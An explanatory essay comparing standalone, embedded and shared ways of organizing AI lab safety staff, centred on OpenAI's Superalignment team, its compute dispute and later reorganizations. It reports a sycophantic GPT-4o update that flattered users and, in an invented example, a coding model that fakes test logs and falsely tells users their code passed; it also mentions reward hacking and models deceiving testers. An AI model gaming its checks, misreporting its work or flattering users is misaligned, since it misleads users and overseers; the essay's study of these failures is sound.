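# Centralized versus embedded organization of safety work in AI labs

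## Safety work in an AI lab and four ways to organize it

AI labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, employ specialists to find and reduce the harm those models could do. These specialists test models for dangerous abilities, train them to refuse harmful requests, look for misuse after release and study how to control systems more capable than today's. Labs still disagree about where these specialists should work. Some labs keep them in a separate safety organization, some place them inside the teams that train models and build products, and some do both. Some people in the field hold that safety is every team's job and needs no function of its own. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, merged its safety and research teams under a single leader as recently as July 2026, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*.

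The way a lab organizes its safety staff affects safety only if it changes what the lab trains or releases. To see where that could happen, readers need to know roughly how a lab makes a model.

### From raw data to a released model

Developers begin by collecting and cleaning data, much of it from the internet. Teams filter this data to remove harmful content and examples that contain dangerous knowledge, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Safety staff can help decide what the filters should catch. In pre-training, the model then learns general patterns from billions or trillions of examples, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Safety staff can test checkpoints, the copies of the model that engineers save during training, but by then a mistake in the data is expensive to undo.

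Post-training turns the resulting base model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces an answer, receives a score and shifts towards the kind of answer that scores well. The score may reflect what human raters prefer, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For mathematics and code, it can come from an automatic check of whether the answer is correct. Whoever designs the scoring strongly influences how the model will behave, so safety staff at this stage propose reward signals, write examples of how to handle a harmful request and inspect the training environments, which consist of practice tasks and their scoring rules.

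A small change to how a model is scored in training can make it behave badly. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, whose training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. The updated model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's early diagnosis, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was that several changes, each of which had looked good alone, had together weakened the main reward signal that limited flattery.

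Safety work sometimes includes deciding whether a training run should go ahead. OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August 2026 while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

Evaluation means testing a model during and after training. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the model evaluator METR, found that developers typically plan evaluations during training, before deployment and after deployment. Some tests are automatic. In others, known as red-teaming, specialists try to bypass the model's safeguards with misleading instructions, role-play or repeated questions. When Anthropic, another large lab, assessed its model Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, it also investigated reward hacking, in which a model earns its score without doing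 the task.

Launch review determines which of these results can block a model's release. At the time of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI's blocking tests dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for deception and hallucination (a model's confident falsehoods), but used those tests more to track progress than to block a launch. The company later committed to treating such faults as grounds for blocking a launch. Its more recent policy for severe risks, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, bars deployment when the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, unless further safeguards bring it down.

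By launch review, though, the easy fixes are shallow. When Anthropic tested its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models in 2026, it found they handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than before. It addressed this mostly by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, and left fixing the problem in training to future releases.

After release, staff monitor use with automatic classifiers, human review and investigations, and they respond to incidents. OpenAI began rolling out the flattering update on a Thursday, changed the system prompt late that Sunday and began restoring the old version the next day. Labs now combine safeguards at several stages so that the failure of any one does less damage, a strategy that the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence-in-depth. Safety staff can therefore intervene at several stages, and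 they have different colleagues to persuade at each.

Some safety work isn't tied to a particular model. OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company announced in 2023 and dissolved in May 2024, researched how to align powerful models, or make them act as people intend. *On AI Alignment and 'Superalignment'*, in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, supported the dissolution, arguing that separate safety functions easily become internal watchdogs and set the company against itself. A reader replied that Superalignment was a research project and that OpenAI's trust and safety team was closer to a watchdog. This is a good point, and it applies to other labs too, because an arrangement that suits the people who check next month's product may not suit the people who study models several years away.

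### What "embedded" can mean

People who say a lab has embedded its safety staff may mean any of four things. The staff may sit with a model or product team and share its meetings and code. The team's manager may review their performance and thereby influence their pay and promotion. The manager may set their priorities, such as whether they spend the month on the coming launch or on a problem that will matter in two years. The team may also control the budget and compute (the processing power for training and experiments) their work needs.

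Where safety researchers work does not determine who controls their work. OpenAI agreed in 2026 to let four outside evaluators examine its systems, and researchers from one of them, Goodfire, will work at OpenAI and analyse models during training runs, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. They will be as close to the training as any employee could be, but they belong to another firm, which intends to publish what it finds. Conversely, a safety group could have its own floor and name while its head needs a product executive's approval for every large experiment.

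The four arrangements differ on these points as follows.

| Arrangement | Where safety staff sit | Who reviews their performance | Who sets their priorities | Who controls their compute and budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone safety organization | In their own group | The head of safety | The head of safety | The head of safety |
| Embedded safety staff | In a model or product team | That team's manager | That team's manager | That team's manager |
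| Hub-and-spoke | In a central group (the hub) and in other teams (the spokes) | The hub, the team's manager or both | The hub for standards, the team for daily work | Split between hub and team |
| Shared-responsibility model | Nowhere in particular: no separate safety staff exist | Each team's manager, for everyone in the team | Each team | Each team |

Few labs will match a row of the table exactly. Hub-and-spoke is the least specific of the four structures, because a specialist whose promotion depends on the hub is in a very different position from one whose promotion depends on the product manager, even if both attend the same meetings. The table also omits a distinction that risk managers in other industries care about, between the people who manage a risk, those who oversee them, and those who audit the whole system. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) suggests how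 AI companies could adopt a model based on this distinction. Because the model divides duties, a lab could use it with more than one of the structures above.

### Influence

Influence is a change in a training, product or release decision that would not have happened without the safety staff. Often nobody outside the lab can tell what it would have done without those staff, but this is still the right test because easier measures can stay the same while influence rises or falls.

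The number of safety staff at a lab does not show how well placed they are to hold back a dangerous model. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team and divided the work among senior staff in existing teams. Nobody appeared to have lost a job. OpenAI denied that it had disbanded the team and said that the leaders of this research all reported to its head of safety. On either account, headcount would change little or not at all, even if the staff had become better or worse placed to hold back a model. A few days after the reported split, OpenAI slowed work on its next model because of the model's hacking abilities. The company had not said who made that decision, so the slowdown is not evidence for or against either structure.

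Job titles are also a poor measure of influence. A head of safety may have no influence, having never changed a launch date through their advice. A junior engineer may talk a colleague out of using a bad reward signal without any record of it. Such unrecorded influence is probably common, and leaving it out makes early, informal work look weaker than it is.

Published research can also fail to affect decisions, and so can an explicit warning. Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI was already researching emotional reliance and related problems, but that research was not yet part of its launch process. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their doubts against good test scores and the approval of users who had tried the model, and decided to launch. It later called this the wrong decision. The testers were model designers and not necessarily safety staff, so the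 case shows how much weight OpenAI gave to expert doubts that spring, not specifically to doubts from safety staff.

An arrangement that gives safety staff more influence also lets their mistakes do more harm. Hyperdimensional's essay blames work done in the name of safety and ethics for making Google's Gemini model an embarrassment to the company.

### An invented example: the faked tests

In an invented case, a lab plans to release a coding model in two weeks. In one reinforcement learning environment, the model is supposed to write a program, run tests on it and submit a log. An automatic checker gives a reward if the log ends with a line reporting success. A safety researcher discovers that the program checks only that line. The model has learned to write the line without running the tests, and in trials it now sometimes tells users that their code has passed when it has not.

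An engineer can repair the checker in an afternoon. To remove the habit from the model, the lab would have to repeat part of the training, which takes ten days and a block of chips that another team has reserved, and then repeat the evaluations, which would delay the release. Alternatively, it could add an instruction against false reports to the system prompt, monitor for them, release on time and correct the training in the next version. The researcher has had the most influence if the lab reruns the training because of her finding, some if it only adds the instruction and monitoring for now, and none if it releases the model unchanged, however good her report.

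In a lab with a standalone safety organization, the head of safety is the first to hear about the fault. The post-training team owns the environment, so neither the head of safety nor the researcher can fix it, and the team learns of the fault from outsiders two weeks before a deadline. However, the head of safety can go directly to the executives who approve releases and has no launch date to meet. Whether that is enough to stop the release depends on whether the lab lets the head of safety veto it or only argue against it.

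An embedded researcher tells the engineer who wrote the checker, who sits at the next desk, and they fix it by the evening. Their manager hears about the problem at about the same time and can ask for the rerun or hold the model back, but has also promised the release date. If the manager prefers the system prompt, the researcher can press for a delay only by bypassing the person who decides her promotion.

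Under hub-and-spoke, the researcher reports both to her team's manager and to the hub. The team makes the repair. The hub's power comes from the standards it has set. If one of them bars any model that falsifies test results, the release stops until somebody senior grants an exception. If no standard covers the fault because the hub didn't foresee it, the hub can only argue against the release.

A lab that uses the shared-responsibility model has no safety researcher, so an engineer has to notice the problem in the course of other work. That engineer's team hears about it first. The team can fix the checker immediately and, like anyone in the company, can ask for the release to be delayed. The managers in charge of the release then decide, and nobody outside their team is responsible for finding out what they decided or why.

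In the first three arrangements, someone well above the researcher normally makes the final decision. Under OpenAI's framework, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, and internal teams can inform their decisions in some circumstances, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored AI companies' published safety policies. The same study found that no company had an established central function to coordinate all its risk management, and the median score on that point was zero. Published policies are an incomplete guide to what happens inside a company, but they suggest that the choice among the four arrangements usually determines who can make a case to the executives, how early and with what evidence, and less often who can say no.

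### Where the positions part

Advocates of embedding and advocates of separation disagree first about whether models benefit from a separate group's research. Suppose the standalone group in the example had built a tool for finding faulty checkers a year earlier. The tool would help only if the post-training team ran it, and advocates of embedding doubt that busy engineers use work from a group they rarely meet. Advocates of separation answer that a researcher with a launch every few weeks would never have had time to build the tool.

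The need for independence favors a central team. An embedded researcher knows the checker better than an outsider does, but she also knows how a delay would hurt her colleagues, and after two years among them she may see a falsified log as a minor bug. A central reviewer is free of that pressure but may lack the knowledge to tell a minor bug from a serious one.

Supporters and critics of the shared model disagree mainly about how it affects engineers' sense of responsibility. Supporters expect engineers to take more care when they cannot leave safety to a department, while critics expect each engineer to assume that somebody else has done the safety checks.

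People also disagree about when safety work should happen. Someone thinking about safety could have caught the fault with an afternoon's work when the team designed the environment, months before release. A review of the finished model comes too late for that, but only such a review examines the model customers will get, with the effects of all the training changes combined.

A researcher in any part of the company needs access to code and compute to make her case. Without the checker's code she can only point to the model's odd behaviour, and she needs compute to show that ten days of retraining would fix it.

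## The case for a standalone safety organization

Supporters of a standalone safety organization argue that product managers have little reason to fund some safety work. A manager with a launch in six weeks will gladly give computing power to a researcher who is fixing the model. But the same manager gains nothing from a method that the lab may need in three years, and is worse off if a researcher shows that the launch should wait. Supporters conclude that a lab that wants such work needs someone other than the manager to employ the researchers who do it.

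A lab can give its safety staff their own group. It can also have the head of that group report to someone who is not responsible for launches. Several of the arguments for a standalone organization require only the first step, though supporters sometimes treat the two as one.

### Arguments for a separate group

Some safety problems concern models that do not exist yet. RLHF works because people can tell a good answer from a bad one, but nobody knows how well it will work on a million lines of code that no reviewer can follow. Research on that question takes years, and a specialist in a product team would have to put it aside for every launch. A separate group protects the work if its head sets the priorities and keeps the budget from one launch to the next. The group's head can still report to the lab's head of research, provided the latter doesn't take back people and chips whenever a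 launch runs late.

The case for protecting long-term safety research depends partly on whether the distant danger is real. Goldman's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported that the prominent AI researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun considered the danger overhyped and thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human work, was still decades away. But it also noted that researchers who worked on AGI safety had produced some of the most effective ways of controlling existing models. If so, the research can be useful even to people who doubt its premise.

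Another reason to keep safety researchers together is that few people know how to study a model that may be deceiving its testers. If a lab has 25 of them and spreads them over ten product teams, each team gets two or three, too few to run a large experiment and perhaps too few to notice each other's mistakes. A shared group would solve this problem regardless of who its head reports to.

A single group can also spot risks that look acceptable separately but are dangerous together. Suppose a biology team finds that a model can design a dangerous experiment but can't obtain the materials, and a cybersecurity team finds that it can break into ordinary ordering systems but not hardened targets. Each team reports a result below its own limit, and only someone who reads both reports will see that the model might get the materials by breaking into an ordering system. The Next Web raised this objection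 to the reported break-up of OpenAI's Preparedness team in August 2026, arguing that with separate owners for biological and cyber risk, no single team had the whole picture. OpenAI says these owners all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. She could combine their findings, but she would need staff with the time to do it and permission to see every team's results.

### Arguments for a separate reporting line

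A separate safety group can't judge independently if its head answers to the executive in charge of the launch, because the conflict of interest has only moved up a level. OpenAI changed one such arrangement in 2024. Its Safety and Security Committee at first included the chief executive, Sam Altman, and could only make recommendations. That September, Altman left the committee, which became an independent board body under Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, with authority to delay launches until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns, according to Fortune (2024). The committee can hold back a model, but unlike a research group, it depends on other people to find out what is wrong with it.

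A safety team that doesn't report to product executives still reports to someone else inside the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Goldman that what counts as a reasonable view at a lab depends on what the majority thinks and on people's incentives. He was not surprised that labs conclude that their winning the race to AGI would be good for humanity. A head of safety who owns shares in the lab has much the same incentive as the head of product, no matter who reviews her work.

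Supporters also want a named person whom staff, regulators and reporters can hold to account after a bad decision. The Next Web noted that OpenAI did not name Jain as the executive responsible for its work on catastrophic risk until it disputed the reports about Preparedness. A lab could name someone without creating a separate group, by publishing the name of an embedded safety lead. But if a product executive can overrule the named person, that person can only explain afterwards what went wrong. To affect a release, they need a direct route to whoever makes the final decision.

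### Superalignment: the plan

OpenAI's Superalignment team was the fullest attempt at a standalone research group. The company announced the team in *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) and gave it four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. Its members came from OpenAI's earlier alignment team and elsewhere in the company. Other staff remained responsible for the safety of current models such as ChatGPT.

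The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher, roughly as capable as a human one, and then use vast amounts of compute to run it on much of the remaining work. First it needed a way to train models on tasks that people can't judge reliably, partly by using AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems. It would then automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside a model. Finally, it would deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them. Because the plan used compute for work that a larger staff might otherwise have done, a shortage of compute would damage it more than most research.

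OpenAI therefore announced the team with a pledge to dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured to date, over four years, to superintelligence alignment. OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" but added that it expected many teams to contribute. Readers could take the 20% as the team's budget or as the budget for all of OpenAI's work on the problem, which became an important difference later.

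### What the team produced

In December 2023 the team published an experiment on one part of the plan. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a weak supervisor can bring out the abilities of a much stronger model. The team couldn't test human supervision of superhuman models, which did not exist, so it used a small model in place of the human supervisor.

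They first trained the small model on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a much larger model on those flawed labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers, which showed how well it could do with perfect supervision. The measure of success was the performance gap recovered:

(student's score − supervisor's score) ÷ (score with correct answers − supervisor's score)

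For instance, if the small model scores 60%, and the large model scores 90% when trained on correct answers and 75% when trained on the small model's labels, the large model has recovered half the gap. A result of zero would mean it did no better than the small model.

When a model about as capable as GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the performance gap between them. Training GPT-4 to be more confident in its own answers raised this to nearly 80%. No method worked well on every task, and results were particularly poor for reward modelling, which predicts the answers people will prefer. RLHF depends on reward models, and Burns and colleagues concluded that it would probably work poorly for superhuman models unless researchers improved it.

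The experiment may also make the problem look easier than it is. GPT-4 had learned from text by people who could already do the tasks, whereas a superhuman model's best abilities might not come from such examples. A future model may be very good at imitating human judgement, including its errors, while GPT-4 had little training in imitating a small model's errors. The researchers presented their methods as proofs of concept and did not recommend using them in products.

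Work on the question continued after the team was gone. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derived mathematical limits on the strong model's errors and traced them mainly to the quality of the weak supervisor and the training objective. It also warned that a strong model trained for too long on weak labels starts to fit the supervisor's mistakes.

A product manager in 2023 would probably not have funded this research. A reader made a similar point in reply to Dean Ball, whose essay in Hyperdimensional had supported the team's dissolution. The reader argued that a lab can spread safety work through the whole company and still set up a separate research team, which could be worthwhile if it made one important contribution that embedded staff would have missed. The reader conceded that the rest of the company might not use the team's work, and that the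 team could become absorbed in its own problems and fall behind. These are large concessions, because critics' main complaint about separate teams is this kind of isolation.

### The compute and the resignations

OpenAI never gave its Superalignment team compute on the promised scale, according to about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who were interviewed for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). The team got its chips through the company's ordinary budget, which executives reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for more between reviews, but the sources said executives routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions. The team published research, but one source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious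 ideas.

The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, but Leike made the central complaint under his own name. *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a later daily.dev summary of a New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at 1 to 2% of compute. Another later summary, *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, adds that the team often had the oldest hardware.

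Whether OpenAI broke its promise is harder to say, because there was no agreed way to measure it. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1 or 2% at first and most of the compute at the end. The promise also covered only compute "secured to date", so the amount was fixed while OpenAI went on acquiring chips. If a lab has 1,000 chips when it makes such a pledge, doubles its stock every year and lends its safety team 200 chips throughout, the team has 20% of the lab's chips in the first year and 2.5% in the fourth. If it lends the team 50, the share falls from 5% to about 0.6%. On the loosest reading, OpenAI could have refused nearly every request for three years and still kept its promise, but no team could plan a four-year research programme on those terms.

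Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in the same week of May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute, as Axios reported in *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities and thought safety had come to matter less than "shiny products". He wanted the company to put much more effort into preparing for its next generations of models, including security, monitoring and the effects on society. Much of this lay outside his own team's research. Leike was objecting to what the whole company chose to work on, and his complaints give no reason to think his team would have done better inside the product teams.

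OpenAI then disbanded the team and told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it would reassign them. John Schulman, another cofounder, became the scientific lead for alignment, but he too had left by late August. Kokotajlo estimated that about 16 of OpenAI's roughly 30 AGI safety staff remained, Goldman reported. That is one critic's estimate, and he could not speak for everyone's reasons, but known departures are consistent with it. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* had twelve authors, at least seven of whom had left OpenAI by then, including Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who had lost their jobs before the team was disbanded. Some of the researchers who stayed moved to teams that let them do similar work. Leike joined Anthropic, where he said he would continue to work on weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research.

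### OpenAI's account

When OpenAI dissolved a high-profile safety team, it told Bloomberg that it was integrating the group more deeply across its research to help meet its safety goals. Daily Maverick also ran the story, as *OpenAI Dissolves High-Profile Safety Team After Chief Scientist Sutskever’s Exit* (2024). OpenAI still had other safety teams, including Preparedness, and safety staff on teams across the company.

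Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered Leike in a joint note. According to Axios, they thanked him, said that safety work had to keep pace with each new model and accepted that their safety standards might delay releases. They also called for a tight feedback loop and for "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn took this to mean much more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on future ones. The full text, reproduced in the forum thread *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*, also promised to continue research on different timescales. OpenAI's leaders had therefore not given up long-term safety research, though they no longer had a team devoted solely to it.

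In a letter published by Senator Schatz's office, senators asked OpenAI what it was doing to honor its pledge to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to safety research or, if it did not plan to honor it, what percentage it was dedicating. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would continue to uphold the promise over multiple years (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). Altman wrote in a post that the 20% was for safety efforts "across the entire company" (Engadget, *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*).

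In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI did say that many teams would contribute, which supports its position on that point. But it assigned the compute to superintelligence alignment and listed the safety of current models as separate, existing work. If any safety work counts towards the pledge, OpenAI could use the whole 20% on projects such as a filter for the next version of ChatGPT, and none on the research it created the team to do.

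### Did the structure fail?

Superalignment had its own leaders and agenda, but it did not control its compute. The case is therefore better evidence about a separate group that depends on other executives for resources than about a fully standalone organization. We also can't learn much from it about whether the team's research would eventually have changed how OpenAI trained its models, because the four-year plan was tried for only ten months and relied heavily on the missing compute.

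The team began with about as much internal standing as a safety group could hope for, since Sutskever was a cofounder, the chief scientist and a board member. In November 2023 he voted to dismiss Altman. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever never came back to work. Five sources told Kahn that the team's trouble getting compute grew worse after that, and sources said that Sutskever had been the only member with enough influence to argue successfully for chips. Another source said the trouble had existed from the beginning. Both accounts are discouraging for a lab that wants to copy the arrangement, because either a four-year programme depended on one man's relationship with the chief executive, or even a chief scientist with a board seat could not get the chips.

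Critics of OpenAI blame the company's priorities. A commentary in Lawfare concluded that the best explanation for the team's end was that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. A more charitable explanation is that OpenAI's leaders believed the same chips would do more for safety if staff used them to test models then in development. The refusals and the decision to move the researchers fit both explanations. To distinguish between them, an outsider would need to know how much compute OpenAI gave to its other safety work in those months, and the company has not given a figure more exact than the 20%.

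A sceptic about standalone groups could reply that their lack of control over resources was to be expected. Compute is among a lab's largest costs, and no chief executive will readily give a fifth of it to people whose work isn't needed for the next product. A separate group is also easy to cut, because taking away its compute doesn't delay a launch. I find this the most serious objection to the standalone model, and embedding only partly answers it. Embedded staff depend on the same executives and also on a product manager. They may find it easier to get compute for work that helps the coming launch, but not for research that won't matter for years.

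Separation did make the dispute visible. Because OpenAI had named a team and published the share of chips it would get, Leike's complaint was easy to understand, reporters could compare the promise with what the team received, and senators could ask about the difference. If a product manager had turned down an embedded researcher's request for the same chips, outsiders would probably never have heard of it. Publicity came too late to help Superalignment, though. OpenAI had promised a percentage over four years and left the timing to executives who had other teams asking for the same chips. A lab that wanted to give a standalone group a fairer trial could promise a named team a fixed number of chip-hours each quarter and require the board's consent for any cut.

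## The case for placing safety staff in model and product teams

Engineers in an AI lab shape a model mostly through small, quick choices, such as how much weight to give a reward, which documents to filter out, or whether to let a doubtful training run continue. They rarely write these choices down for a committee, so a separate safety group usually learns of them from the finished model, if at all. Advocates of embedding therefore want safety specialists present when engineers make these choices, with the skills and permissions to change the code themselves.

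### What a specialist gains by joining the team

An embedded specialist hears about a decision while it is still easy to change. Suppose a post-training team plans to reward a model for finishing tasks quickly. At the planning meeting, the specialist can ask whether the model will learn to skip checking its work, and the team can test this with a small trial run. A reviewer who receives the model six weeks later has to notice the skipped checks, work out which of perhaps forty changes caused them, and persuade the team to give up a change that improved scores.

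An embedded specialist can also fix the problem herself, as with the faked tests, whereas a central researcher has to write a recommendation and wait for someone else to find the time.

Much safety code also serves the product, as Dean Ball pointed out in his Hyperdimensional essay of May 2024. Researchers developed RLHF to align models, and it then made ChatGPT useful to a mass market. A lab that wants all its safety work in one department must either give that department RLHF, and with it part of the product, or leave RLHF with the product team and deprive the department of one of its best tools. Ball accepted that some tasks, such as automated red-teaming, are clearly safety work, and a lab can separate those more easily.

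Engineers are also more likely to believe a specialist's warnings if she shares their work. Responding to a warning takes time, and engineers often have to decide within a day whether to act on it, with little to go on except the record of the person who gives it. If she has worked with them for a year, they know how often she was right, and they have also heard her say that a problem was too small to matter. An outside reviewer may be just as careful, but the engineers hear from him only when he objects. The embedded specialist may, however, start to raise fewer objections to protect her standing, which is one way capture begins.

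Faster releases strengthen the case for embedding safety staff. In a July 2026 memo, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that the company was training models "at a much faster cadence" and had greatly shortened its release cycles. He wrote that this made coordinating safety work harder than ever, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), which relayed a report by Wired. If a hypothetical central group needs two weeks to learn what is new in a model and assess it, six releases a year take up twelve weeks. Twenty-four releases take up forty-eight, leaving time for almost nothing else.

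Embedded staff save part of those two weeks because they already know what is new. A thorough test still takes just as long no matter who runs it, and spreading the same people over more teams doesn't add staff hours. A lab could also solve its coordination problem by releasing models less often.

People who work closely with a model may also find faults that nobody has thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for very long tasks and released to a limited group of internal users. It failed in ways that existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations, improved the model's alignment on long tasks and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before it restored limited access. A team that sees the failures, writes the tests and retrains the model can do all this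 quickly. But OpenAI published its account only ten days after news broke that it was merging its safety and research teams. Much of the work probably predated the merger, so a lab may not need to embed its safety staff to learn from such failures.

### "Us vs. them"

Ball argued against internal watchdogs on the grounds that product engineers and managers come to see the safety department as an opponent and discount even its legitimate warnings. He quoted the safety scientist Sidney Dekker, who wrote that growing safety bureaucracies turn safety from an ethical responsibility of the people who do the work into a bureaucratic accountability to people who don't do that work.

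Ball drew his evidence from four disasters. He said that safety-focused teams had raised concerns about the faults that later destroyed the space shuttles Challenger (a rubber seal) and Columbia (shedding foam), but that managers had ignored the concerns, partly because they treated safety as a formality. He thought that safety teams at the Deepwater Horizon oil rig and the Fukushima nuclear plant had concentrated on regulatory compliance and employees' conduct and had missed larger risks. He added that all four disasters had complex causes.

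The shuttle disasters support embedding less well than Ball suggests. If the safety teams had already found the danger, their problem was that they lacked the power to stop a launch. NASA could have given them more influence by moving them in with the engineers, but it could also have given them a veto. The oil rig and the nuclear plant support his case better because, by his account, the safety teams there were too far from the work to see the problem.

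Ball's conclusion was also milder than his examples. He thought some central oversight was essential and objected to relying on a separate team alone. He conceded that Dekker's description is a poor fit for a research group such as Superalignment.

Some safety specialists shared his worry. The Information, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* (2024), reported that several thought separating Superalignment from the rest of OpenAI's research might have been a mistake from the start, partly because it could set the two sides against each other. The article does not name them in its opening argument, but people in their position had no launch to protect, which makes their view more interesting than a product manager's would be. The article also gave critics good reason for scepticism, because OpenAI's new structure seemed to put more power directly under Altman. A critic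 could agree that the researchers belonged closer to their colleagues and still think the wrong people were in charge of them.

### OpenAI's merger in July 2026

Two years later OpenAI applied the argument to its whole safety organization. Chen's memo put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Chen told Wired that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches, PYMNTS reported. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, told staff that week that he was leaving. Saachi Jain became interim head, reporting to Glaese.

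Heidecke's job had covered model alignment, rule-based reward systems and evaluations for dangerous capabilities, according to The Next Web. He left after the reorganization, but Wired gave no reason for his departure, so it is weak evidence that he objected to the new structure. OpenAI had already dispersed smaller groups, including AGI Readiness in 2024 and Mission Alignment in February 2026.

The merger was a smaller step towards embedding than Chen's language implied. The safety teams remained a separate organization with its own head. OpenAI announced that this head would now report to an executive who was also responsible for research. It did not announce that safety specialists would move into the teams that train models, or that those teams' managers would review the specialists' work.

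Glaese's double role could still produce the earlier involvement that Chen wanted. She can assign a safety specialist to a research project on its first day and settle disagreements between the two sides without going to the chief executive. Critics counter, The Next Web reported, that a safety team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay or block a product. If a fix would delay research by a month, separate heads of research and safety would have to take the dispute to someone else. Glaese can decide alone, though she is responsible for both sides and any gain for one comes at the other's expense. She does at least have some distance from sales, since Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, runs the ChatGPT business.

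### The Preparedness dispute

The Financial Times report of August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team and OpenAI's denial agree on more than the headlines suggested.

Both accounts describe a division of the work by subject. In a statement carried in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), OpenAI named three areas with their own research leaders: cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement (AI that helps build better AI). No one seems to dispute that Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI had hired from Anthropic in February to run Preparedness, no longer ran it. He stayed at the company to study the implications of self-improving AI, according to The Next Web.

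The disagreement is about whether a team still exists around those leaders. Engadget updated *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) to apologize for its first version and say it understood that Scandinaro's move was the only change. The Next Web added OpenAI's denial but kept its original article, and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report. The Financial Times had written that the new leaders were inside existing teams, while OpenAI said that they all reported to Jain. Both could be true, because a cybersecurity specialist can sit with the engineers and still report to Jain.

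Brockman's defence of the changes complicates OpenAI's denial. He said that the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. Replacing or removing one manager would not produce that integration, so either more had changed than Engadget understood, or Brockman was describing the wider merger of July. OpenAI could resolve most of this uncertainty by publishing who the leaders are, who reviews their performance and who combines their findings into one judgement about a model.

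Preparedness had not been a stable team before August, either. Aleksander Mądry set it up in 2023, and OpenAI moved him to another research role the following year, according to Palazzolo's *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, a later head, stepped down in 2025 and became an intern on a healthcare team. An OpenAI spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete at the time that the company had consolidated all safety governance under its Safety Advisory Group. Scandinaro then led the team for about five months. A team that loses three heads in roughly two years is unlikely to have much authority over a launch, wherever it sits in the organization, so OpenAI may have dismantled less than its critics assumed.

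Mądry left OpenAI in May 2026 and returned in October to work with Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, on the pace of AI progress and how it should affect the company's strategy, according to Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026). Mądry said that AI had entered a different phase, in which safety had to become a central priority. His return gives the research leadership a senior adviser who knows the old Preparedness work, but the announcement did not include plans to re-create a separate team.

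### What OpenAI has decided since the merger

OpenAI continued to assess severe risks, contrary to fears that this work had stopped. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report it published with that model in September, has a chapter on preparedness, as well as chapters on alignment and on monitorability, the extent to which people can follow a model's reasoning. However, readers can't tell from the preparedness chapter's test results how much weight anyone gave them.

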